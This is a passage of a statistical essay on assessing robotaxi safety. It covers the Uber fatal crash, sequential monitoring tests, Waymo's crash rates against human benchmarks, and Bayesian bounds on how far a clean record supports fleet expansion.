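Over 3 million miles, human drivers would have caused 0.035 deaths on average, with a 3.4% chance of at least one death. Over 4 million miles, that chance rises to 4.5%. Both figures are below the conventional 5% threshold, though not by much, which suggests that Uber's cars and operators together were deadlier than ordinary drivers.

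In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Smith (2018) objected that one death is too few to give a reliable rate. He was right that one death can't show precisely how much the rate differs from the human rate. One death in 3 million miles is 29 times the human rate, but the 95% lower and upper bounds are 1.5 and 136 times. A single death can still be evidence that the rate is higher than the benchmark when the benchmark predicts almost none.

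A more serious problem is that people made the calculation because somebody had died. Several companies were testing cars, and a death in any of their programmes would have prompted the same comparison. If ten companies had each driven 3 million miles with exactly the human death rate, the chance of at least one death would have been 29%. Robohub's *Uber's fatal crash* takes the reasonable middle position that the death might not prove much statistically but came "uncomfortably soon" in the history of automated driving.

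If Herzberg had survived, the upper bound on the death rate after 3 million miles without a death would still have been one per million miles, 86 times the human rate. That much driving could therefore provide some evidence that the programme was dangerous, but almost none that it was safe.

The investigation revealed much more than the death rate could. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. When it finally recognised the emergency, it waited one second before reacting, a delay Uber had added because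 it was concerned about false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds.

Engineers could repair these faults without first comparing the cars with human drivers. The driving done before the crash hadn't made the faults obvious, either. The NTSB reports that Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a death, they would have ruled out only death rates above 6 per 100,000 trips. The fleet had also been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving itself, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

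### Looking at the data more than once

The 5% false-alarm rate applies when the analyst tests once, after an amount of exposure fixed in advance. During a rollout, people look at the record every week and after every serious incident, and each look adds to the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a regulator monitors a fleet for 86 million miles, over which human drivers would cause one death on average. After each death, the regulator applies an ordinary 5% test to the miles driven so far. The test raises an alarm if the first death comes within 4.4 million miles, the second within 30.6 million, the third within 70.3 million, or the fourth at any point in the 86 million. If the fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11%. Over five times the distance, it exceeds 18%, and it keeps rising as long as monitoring continues.

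The error can also favour the operator, as in the earlier example of extending a stage after a harm. A dangerous car is also more likely to pass if a company fixes its software after each failure and restarts the test.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first, the sequential probability ratio test. At every point, the analyst calculates how much more probable the record would be under one specified harm rate than under another. To test whether a car is ten times as deadly as human drivers, let k be the number of deaths so far and μ the number human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The logarithm of the probability ratio is:

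k × ln(10) − 9μ

Each death adds 2.3 to this score, and each harm-free mile lowers it slightly. For a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%, the analyst concludes that the car is ten times as deadly as human drivers if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and that it matches them if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. Monitoring continues while the score is between these limits. With no deaths, monitoring would end after about 15 million miles. Uber's fatal crash at 3 million miles would have brought the score to 1.99, which is some evidence that the car is deadlier but is below the upper limit.

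The result depends heavily on the alternative that the analyst chooses. If the regulator had tested for a car twice as deadly, each death would have added only 0.69, and an alarm would have required at least five deaths. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives this sensitivity as a reason vaccine researchers often use a different test.

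The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, avoids this choice by using the relative risk that fits the data best. CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring programme that receives weekly data from electronic health records, uses it to watch for rare side effects. Whenever the count k is higher than the benchmark count μ, the score is:

μ − k + k × ln(k/μ)

The analyst decides in advance how long to monitor, measured in benchmark events, and stops with an alarm if the score reaches a critical value. For monitoring that lasts until one benchmark event, Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 2.854, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5% however often the analyst checks the score. With a human rate of one death per 86 million miles, this critical value gives the following boundary.

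| Deaths so far | Benchmark deaths at the boundary | MaxSPRT raises an alarm if they occur within | Ordinary 5% test raises an alarm if they occur within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 1.9 million miles | 4.4 million miles |
| 2 | 0.195 | 16.7 million miles | 30.6 million miles |
| 3 | 0.504 | 43.4 million miles | 70.3 million miles |
| 4 | 0.904 | 77.7 million miles | 86 million miles (the end) |
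| 5 | 1 | 86 million miles (the end) | – |

For Uber's record, μ is 0.035 and k is 1, so the score is 0.035 − 1 + ln(1/0.035) = 2.39. The death would not have raised an alarm under this plan, although it is statistically significant on the ordinary test. A second death before 16.7 million miles would have raised one.

According to Kulldorff and Silva, the test has a 98.7% chance of detecting a tenfold risk within one benchmark event, and takes 0.22 benchmark events on average to do so. For the fleet, that is about 19 million miles and two deaths. The chance of detecting a doubled risk over the same period is only 18.5%. Monitoring for 20 benchmark events raises that chance to 92%, but when the test does detect the doubled risk, it takes 600 million miles on average, in which the fleet would have caused about 14 deaths.

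Kulldorff and Silva find that requiring a minimum number of events before any alarm can improve the test. With 20 benchmark events and a doubled risk, a minimum of three raises the power from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average time to an alarm by about 5%. They consider a minimum of three to six reasonable for vaccines and drugs already on the market. A minimum of three would be hard to defend for robotaxi deaths, because the regulator would have to wait for a third death even if the first two came in the first week. A minimum is better suited to harms that are more frequent and less serious.

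These boundaries also assume that the analyst knows the benchmark count. When that count is uncertain, analysts can use a conditional version of the test, for which *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives exact critical values. Analysts may also have to wait for complete counts of harms. Vaccine researchers count harms within a set number of days after each dose, so the count for the latest doses is incomplete until those days have passed. Harms that people report weeks after using a chatbot would require a similar delay.

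Confidence sequences suit an operator who wants an upper bound that stays valid at every look, without a fixed end date. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. One way to construct it is to average the probability of the record over many possible harm rates, weighted by an exponential distribution with mean 1/b, and to exclude any rate that makes the record more than 20 times less probable than this average. After n units without harm, the upper bound is:

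ln(20 × (1 + n/b)) / n

The operator chooses b beforehand, ideally near the exposure at which it is likely to make the decision. The bound is 3.7/n when n equals b and 5.4/n when n is ten times b, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. An operator who wants to be able to check the record at any time therefore needs about 23% more harm-free exposure to exclude the same harm rate in the first case, and 80% more in the second.

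## What robotaxi mileage has shown so far

Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator that regularly publishes how far its cars drive without a human behind the wheel, so nearly all the public evidence on robotaxi crash rates comes from its fleet. Waymo's safety page gives 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. That is enough to show that the cars have fewer injury crashes and fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, but not enough to show the same for deaths.

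### Which crashes became testable, and when

As calculated earlier, a car whose crash rate is 80% below the human rate has an 87% chance of being shown to crash less often than human drivers after covering a distance in which they would average 6.3 crashes. Under Waymo's current benchmarks, that distance is 1.7 million miles for crashes with any injury, 3.9 million for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and 30 million for crashes with a serious injury or worse. For deaths, at the national rate, it is about 525 million. Waymo's results have arrived in the same order, with those for more common harms coming before those for rarer ones.

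Waymo passed its first million rider-only miles in January 2023. *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports no injuries and two collisions that qualified for a federal database of police-reported crashes in which a vehicle was towed. It also reports 18 minor contacts, including one in which the wind blew a plastic sign against a car. Whether a million miles without an injury was significant depends on the benchmark. Later that year, Waymo's researchers used a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, which would give human drivers a 6% chance of having no injury crashes over that distance. At the current benchmark of 3.77, which reflects more driving in dangerous districts, the chance is 2%.

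By October 2023, Waymo had driven 7.1 million rider-only miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found significantly fewer injury crashes and fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks, both overall and separately in San Francisco and Phoenix. A reduction in airbag crashes was found at about 22 million miles, in data to June 2024. A copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev puts that reduction at 84%, or 26 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. By January 2025, at 56.7 million miles, there was enough data to test for a difference in serious-injury crashes.

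After that, the extra miles mainly allowed comparisons within smaller groups. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) describes an update that added detailed results for Austin. At 220 million miles, in March 2026, the results for injury and airbag crashes in Atlanta became statistically significant.

The next table compares some of the early results with the current ones. The counts are calculated from the published rates and percentages. The intervals are two-sided and treat the human rate as exact.

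| Miles and end of data | Kind of crash | Crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million, October 2023 | Police-reported | 33 | 15 | 55% (26–75%) |
| 7.1 million, October 2023 | Any injury | 20 | 3 | 85% (56–97%) |
| 22 million, June 2024 | Airbag deployment | 31 | 5 | 84% (62–95%) |
| 271.3 million, June 2026 | Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
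| 271.3 million, June 2026 | Airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| 271.3 million, June 2026 | Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The estimate for injury crashes has hardly moved since 2023, but its interval is now about a seventh as wide.

The lower half of the table omits minor crashes because nobody knows how many of them human drivers have. They are the most frequent crashes and would otherwise be the easiest to test. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes with any property damage or injury against several benchmarks. Three of the six comparisons showed a significant reduction, but they advised caution with all six. Waymo (2025) dropped this comparison after the federal reporting rules changed in June of that year. Under the new rules, an operator must report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage if its own car struck something, but may not have to if another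 car struck it. No data on human drivers follow the same pattern. Waymo also took police-reported crashes off its main page, because California police records leave out many crashes that cause only property damage. Severe crashes are easier to compare fairly, but it takes far more miles to get results from them.

### The 56.7-million-mile study

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by much the same group of researchers, was the first study to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file under the federal order, and its mileage from the company's website. They built the human benchmarks from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, limited to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. They then sorted the crashes into 11 types, such as intersection collisions,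 collisions with cyclists and single-vehicle crashes.

Injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes were all significantly less frequent than the benchmarks. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% lower (interval 76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent, although this is weak reassurance for the rarer types. Even at 271 million miles, the difference in head-on crashes with an airbag deployment could be due to chance. Waymo's page lists nine where human drivers would have had 13, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have nine or fewer about 17% of the time.

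To calculate the interval for a reduction, the researchers treat each crash as randomly coming from one of the two groups. If Waymo's cars and human drivers had equal crash rates, the probability that a crash involved a Waymo car would equal Waymo's share of the combined miles. The number of Waymo crashes then follows a binomial distribution, and the interval contains every ratio of the two rates compatible with the observed number. Because human drivers cover billions of miles, almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count. In an example on Waymo's page, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million Waymo miles, adding human data beyond about 100 million miles barely changes the interval.

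### Which human drivers, and how many of their crashes

These intervals cover only chance. They don't cover the possibility that the human benchmark is wrong.

Location makes the largest visible difference. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, 90% below the rate for human drivers there but only 66% below the rate for those in Phoenix. To account for location, Waymo has weighted the benchmark since October 2024 by where in each city its cars drive. Human crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the state mileage data are annual averages.

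The benchmark also includes every driver on those roads, including drunk, distracted and exhausted ones, and many old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety, but a regulator might reasonably want robotaxis to match a sober driver in a modern car. The nearest available comparison is a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re led, working with Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Nobody has a good estimate of how far sober drivers travel, so their crash rate remains unknown.

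Professional drivers would be another natural benchmark for robotaxis. Chen and Shladover compared the two in San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), using Uber's records and ride-hailing data from reports by Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. But Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot there, and Cruise about three quarters of a million across its pilot and commercial service. Waymo says no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of crash severities.

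Another dispute is over how to count human crashes that are never reported to the police, an estimated 32% of those with an injury. Waymo multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47 to include them. Without this correction, the expected number of human injury crashes over 271 million miles would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate from several sources with no uncertainty interval of its own, and reporting may differ between cities. But it cannot account for the whole result, and Waymo applies no such correction to airbag and serious-injury crashes.

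Empty cars might also make the fleet look safer. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody in it to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the injury result.

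### Three serious crashes

Waymo's page reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a reduction of 55 crashes. These figures are consistent with about 58 crashes at the human rate and three for Waymo. An exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing these limits by 58 puts Waymo's rate between about 1% and 15% of the human rate.

The interval is wide for so large a fleet, but all of it is far below 100% of the human rate. Waymo uses police codes to decide whether an injury was serious, so it leaves out cases in which it could not obtain a police report. About 40 serious crashes would have to be missing for the fleet's rate to no longer be significantly lower than the human rate. The size of the reduction is more sensitive to missing crashes, since three would lower it from 95% to 90%.

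The number of serious crashes has not changed for some time. In March 2026, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over 170 million miles, and in June it reported 94% fewer, or 47 fewer crashes, over 220 million. Both results imply three crashes, as does the current one. The percentage has risen because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without adding to the count. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over that distance.

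At Waymo's earlier rate of three crashes in 170 million miles, the next 100 million miles would bring 1.8 crashes on average, with a 17% chance of none. Going that far without such a crash therefore does not show that the cars are getting safer.

### Atlanta and the first miles in a city

Waymo's page lists reductions in serious crashes, relative to human drivers, of 89% in Phoenix, 94% in San Francisco and 100% in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The evidence for the three 100% figures varies greatly in strength. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so it is striking that Waymo had none. In Austin they would have had 3.6 on average, with a 3% chance of having none.

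Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. Waymo estimated that typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, while its cars had none. But human drivers would have had a 30% chance, exp(−1.2), of having none either. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate of these crashes in Atlanta could still have been as high as 0.56 per million miles, two and a half times the human rate. By June the distance had grown to 8.6 million miles, and the chance that human drivers would have had none had fallen to 15%. The cars would need to drive 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash to bring the upper bound on their rate down to the human rate.

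The same 5.4 million miles were enough to detect a difference in less severe harm. Injury crashes in Atlanta were 86% below the benchmark and airbag crashes were 94% below, and both differences were statistically significant.

Evidence about injuries of any kind is just as limited at the start of a rollout. The next table shows how many injury crashes human drivers would be expected to have over Waymo's first driverless miles in three cities, at today's benchmark rates. The mileage comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which uses Waymo's records.

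| City and year | Driverless miles | Injury crashes at the human rate | Chance of none | Serious crashes at the human rate | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2020 | 74,000 | 0.14 | 87% | 0.007 | 99% |
| San Francisco, 2022 | 70,000 | 0.47 | 63% | 0.027 | 97% |
| Los Angeles, 2023 | 140,000 | 0.35 | 71% | 0.021 | 98% |

An ordinary human driver would probably have completed any of these distances without hurting anyone. California's minimum of 50,000 miles for each testing phase is shorter than all three. In a phase limited to employees or invited riders, a company would have to drive more than a million miles to learn much about injuries in a new city, and tens of millions to learn much about serious injuries.

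By March 2025, Waymo's cars had been in no reportable crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, neither of which hurt anybody. The company did not compare its record in either city with that of human drivers because it had driven too few miles there. Its confidence in entering a new city must therefore come from its record elsewhere and its tests, not from the first stage of the rollout there.

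### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths. It says its cars have not driven enough miles in its service areas to show a statistically significant difference, and that it will add the comparison later. Its researchers have already published a human benchmark for fatal crashes.

The serious-injury count includes any crash in which police recorded a death, so it limits how many crashes can have been fatal. If the count is complete, between zero and three crashes in 271.3 million miles were fatal. For each possible number, the table gives the upper bound and the chance that human drivers would have had so few deaths at the national rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had 3.3 deaths on average over that distance.

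| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 59% |

The bound would fall below the national rate only if the record contained no deaths, and even then only slightly. If there were a single fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, the record could not support a claim that the cars are less deadly.

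The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's results. It counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's results cover city streets. A matched rate could be higher or lower, and with so few deaths, even a modest difference in that rate would change the result. The evidence does not yet support claiming a difference in deaths in either direction.

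Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles for an earlier period, July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that time. That record gives an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national rate. Ordinary drivers would have had a 55% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

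Published bounds need checking for unit errors. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 7.14 million miles without a death gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, which would be well below the human rate. The rule of three actually gives 0.42 per million miles, or 42 per 100 million, which is 35 times the human rate. The error makes the data appear to prove that the cars were safer than human drivers.

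### An outside check

Most studies of Waymo's safety come from the company or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics have called for more independent ones. The largest independent study so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

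Its researchers, Teoh and colleagues, accounted for unreported human crashes by removing from the robotaxi total any crash that an ordinary person would probably not have reported. Waymo instead added an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They cut these to 736 by excluding incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

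Three reviewers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They counted every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable. They judged a police report unlikely if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They classified about 22% of the crashes as reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, including 64 in driverless operation.

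The 64 crashes over 50 million miles work out to 1.28 per million miles. If that is 68% below the human rate, human drivers have about 4.0 crashes per million miles. The interval for the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance. Judgments about individual crashes add uncertainty that can't be calculated. Still, the reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the two groups handled unreported crashes differently.

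The results differ much more between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. San Francisco's result may be weaker partly because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in denser districts. Incomplete California police records would also make the human rate look too low.

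IIHS cautions that the Austin sample was small because limited operation had begun there only in 2024. For example, three crashes where human drivers would have had 2.9 would give a rate 4% above the benchmark. The confidence interval would run from about a fifth of the human rate to three times it, which is compatible with either a large benefit or serious danger. Waymo's later figures suggest a benefit. By June 2026, its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68. These figures come from far more driving, but they use a different measure and benchmark, so they don't directly correct the IIHS figure.

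IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relies on the company's mileage figures. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are what human drivers would have in about 49 million miles, so the company would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to change the conclusion about injuries. A much smaller error could matter for a single city or a new software version.

### Companies that publish no mileage

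Crash rates can't be calculated for other companies because they lack usable mileage figures. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise between 2021 and 2024 and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and some of these crashes may have happened with a safety operator on board.

Whether Zoox's ten crashes indicate a very safe fleet or a dangerous one depends on how many miles its cars drove. At IIHS's human rate of about 4 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have ten crashes in 2.5 million miles. Zoox's rate was significantly lower than the human one if its cars drove more than about 4.6 million miles in that period, and significantly higher if they drove less than 1.2 million. Crash counts for Tesla's newer service are equally hard to interpret without its driverless mileage.

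*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a robotaxi fleet's crashes than of human drivers', the cars are probably relatively good at intersections. This method works for every company that files federal reports. But a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash twice as often as human drivers, so the method cannot show whether the fleet is safe enough to expand.

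Teoh and colleagues at IIHS say their method of reading every crash description is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want federal reporting to include mileage, and IIHS warns that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Fault, and what one crash can reveal

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and it doesn't publish findings of fault because fault is a legal question. This probably makes its cars look like worse drivers than they are. Of the 183 injury crashes to June 2026, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, for which Waymo's reduction was only 48%. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A robotaxi can do little about a distracted driver behind it except avoid braking unexpectedly.

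Liability claims come closer than crash counts to measuring fault, because the injured person has to argue that the insured party was responsible. The 92% reduction in bodily-injury claims is larger than the 82% reduction in injury crashes, as we would expect if other drivers caused many of the remaining crashes. But the two figures cover different periods and use different benchmarks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to fault.

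A crash in Los Angeles in late July 2026 shows how much the choice of which crashes to count can matter. *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports Waymo's account that another car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo vehicle. If the police report records an incapacitating injury, the crash will count as Waymo's fourth serious one, because the company classifies a crash by the worst injury anywhere in the sequence. Adding it to the June figures would raise the fleet's rate from 5% to 7% of the human rate, and the upper end of the interval from 15% to 18%. If Waymo's account is right, a count limited to crashes that Waymo caused would exclude it.

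Leaving out such cases would remove the most important event in Cruise's record, its October 2023 crash in San Francisco. There too, a human driver hit a pedestrian first. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. An analyst who assigned the whole crash to the human driver would not count the Cruise car's part in it.

The crash gave almost no information about how often Cruise's cars would seriously hurt someone. After one event, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower end. That ratio is the same whatever distance the fleet had driven, so knowing the exact mileage would not have narrowed the interval.

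The crash did reveal a specific fault, because a car must not keep moving with a person underneath it. Engineers and regulators did not need to estimate a rate before they could look for the cause in every car that ran the same software. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and Uber's in Tempe were enough to damage public confidence and end the companies' programmes.

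## How far a clean record supports a larger stage

An operator deciding whether to expand needs to know how many harms the next stage is likely to cause. The operator can predict this from the same record that gives an upper bound on the harm rate, but the prediction depends more than the bound does on what the operator believed beforehand.

### Predicting the next stage

If a stage of n units passes without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/n. A next stage of m units could then bring up to 3m/n harms on average. That is three harms if the two stages are the same size, and 30 if the next stage is ten times as large.

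The operator may also want the probability that the next stage will bring no harm at all. If the rate were r, this probability would be exp(−rm). Since nobody knows r, a Bayesian analyst averages over all the rates that are still plausible. With a flat prior on the rate, the posterior density after n clean units is n·exp(−rn), and the average is:

∫ exp(−rm) · n·exp(−rn) dr = n/(n + m)

With the Jeffreys prior, the same calculation gives the square root of this result, √(n/(n + m)).

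| Size of next stage, relative to the clean record | Harms at the upper bound | Chance of no harm, flat prior | Chance of no harm, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 95% | 98% |
| 11% | 0.33 | 90% | 95% |
| Equal | 3 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 times | 30 | 9% | 30% |
| 100 times | 300 | 1% | 10% |

An operator who wants a 95% chance of no harm can therefore add only about 5% to its exposure under the flat prior, or 11% under the Jeffreys prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the flat-prior result for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. By this result, if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

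They also give a general formula for analysts who do have earlier evidence, which they express through two numbers, a and b:

[(b + n)/(b + n + m)]^a

If the analyst began with a flat prior, b is the earlier exposure and a is the number of earlier harms plus one. For example, Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. On that record alone, the chance of no such crash in the next 8.6 million miles there is 50%. In Waymo's other cities, its cars had three such crashes in 262.7 million miles. If Atlanta is no more dangerous for the cars than those cities, a is 4, b is 262.7 million, and the chance rises to 88%.

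A record does not have to be clean to support expansion. If Waymo doubles its total by driving another 271.3 million miles under the same conditions, the flat prior predicts four more serious-injury crashes on average, with only a 6% chance of none. But there is a 95% chance of nine or fewer, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. That is good reason to allow the expansion if the regulator wants the cars to do better than human drivers, but not if the regulator wants no serious crashes at all.

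### Bootstrapping confidence

Few operators would put a car on the road without some confidence in it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further operation a clean record can justify when the operator starts with such confidence. Bootstrapping here means using the confidence gained in a small stage to justify a larger one, and repeating the process. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing.

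The assessor first states a probability p that the system has no dangerous faults, in which case it would never cause the harm. Only harms that come from the system's own design count, so a crash that a reckless driver causes is excluded. With the remaining probability, 1 − p, the system has some harm rate above zero, and the assessor does not say how high.

Let y be the chance that a faulty system with a particular harm rate would complete the past n units without harm. Its chance of completing those and another kn units is y^(k+1). After a clean record, the chance of no harm in the next kn units is therefore:

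[p + (1 − p)·y^(k+1)] / [p + (1 − p)·y]

The method then uses the value of y that minimizes this chance. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single, intermediate harm rate. This is because a system with a very high rate would already have caused harm, and one with a very low rate would probably get through the next stage without causing any.

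If the next stage is as large as the clean record and p = 0.82, confidence is lowest when faulty products have a harm rate of 0.74/n. Suppose 82 of 100 products are faultless and 18 have this rate. Between eight and nine of the faulty products get through the first stage without causing harm, which leaves about 91 products with clean records. In the next stage, four or five of the remaining faulty products cause a harm, which is about 5% of the 91. The operator can therefore be at least 95% confident that a product with a clean record will cause no harm while it doubles its exposure, whatever the harm rate of the faulty products.

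The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the chance of no harm stays above the chosen level. Because the smallest chance depends only on p and k, this horizon is always a fixed multiple k of past clean operation. Bishop and colleagues give the value of p that each multiple requires.

| Further operation, as a multiple k of the clean record | p needed for 90% confidence | p needed for 95% | p needed for 99% |
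|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For 95% confidence, a prior probability of 0.82 supports doubling the exposure, and 0.92 supports five times as much operation again.

Compounding the risks of successive stages can overstate the total risk. For an operator that doubles its exposure ten times, with a 5% risk each time, compounding gives a 40% chance of harm at some stage. But if the probability p that the system is faultless is 0.82, the chance can't exceed 18%, because a faultless system gets through any number of stages. The 40% figure assumes a different worst-case rate of harm at each stage, but a real system has only one rate.

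Rushby and colleagues argue that aircraft certification already works this way, although regulators do not describe it in these terms. Test flights before certification might number only about 1,000, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. No test programme could justify confidence over that many flights. The regulator needs enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet. With p = 0.93, each step can add ten times as many flights as all previous flights combined, so five steps would take an aircraft type from 1,000 flights past 62 million. Rushby and colleagues had not yet tested this account when they published it, but they proposed to ask certifiers whether they found it plausible and what values of p they would assign.

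### From exposure to calendar time

The horizon's length in months matters as well as its length in miles, because it determines how long the operator has to notice problems and react. If the fleet stays the same size, the two are proportional, so with k = 5, one clean year supports another five years.

If the operator adds vehicles at a constant rate, total exposure grows with the square of the time since it began. Let t be the time so far and h the horizon:

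(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

With k = 5, one clean year now supports only 1.45 more years. The rate at which vehicles arrive doesn't matter if it is constant, but a sudden increase shortens the horizon. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a manufacturer doubles its production after five years, which cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8.

The horizon can drop most at the end of a pilot. In another of their examples, five vehicles operate for two years without harm. The horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed at five, but it is only ten months if ten vehicles then join every month. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months, which gives the operator more time to react.

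Bishop and colleagues do not derive a formula for exponential growth, but the same reasoning provides one. If total exposure doubles every d months, it reaches (k + 1) times its present size after h months, where:

2^(h/d) = k + 1

h = d · log₂(k + 1)

This formula does not include the elapsed time t, so a longer clean record does not lengthen the horizon. The horizon is one doubling time with k = 1 and 2.6 doubling times with k = 5. The next table compares the three patterns after one clean year, at 95% confidence.

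| p | k | Constant fleet | Vehicles added at a constant rate | Total exposure doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 2 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 0.82 | 1 | 12 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 0.90 | 3 | 36 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.92 | 5 | 60 months | 17 months | 21 months |
| 0.93 | 10 | 120 months | 28 months | 28 months |

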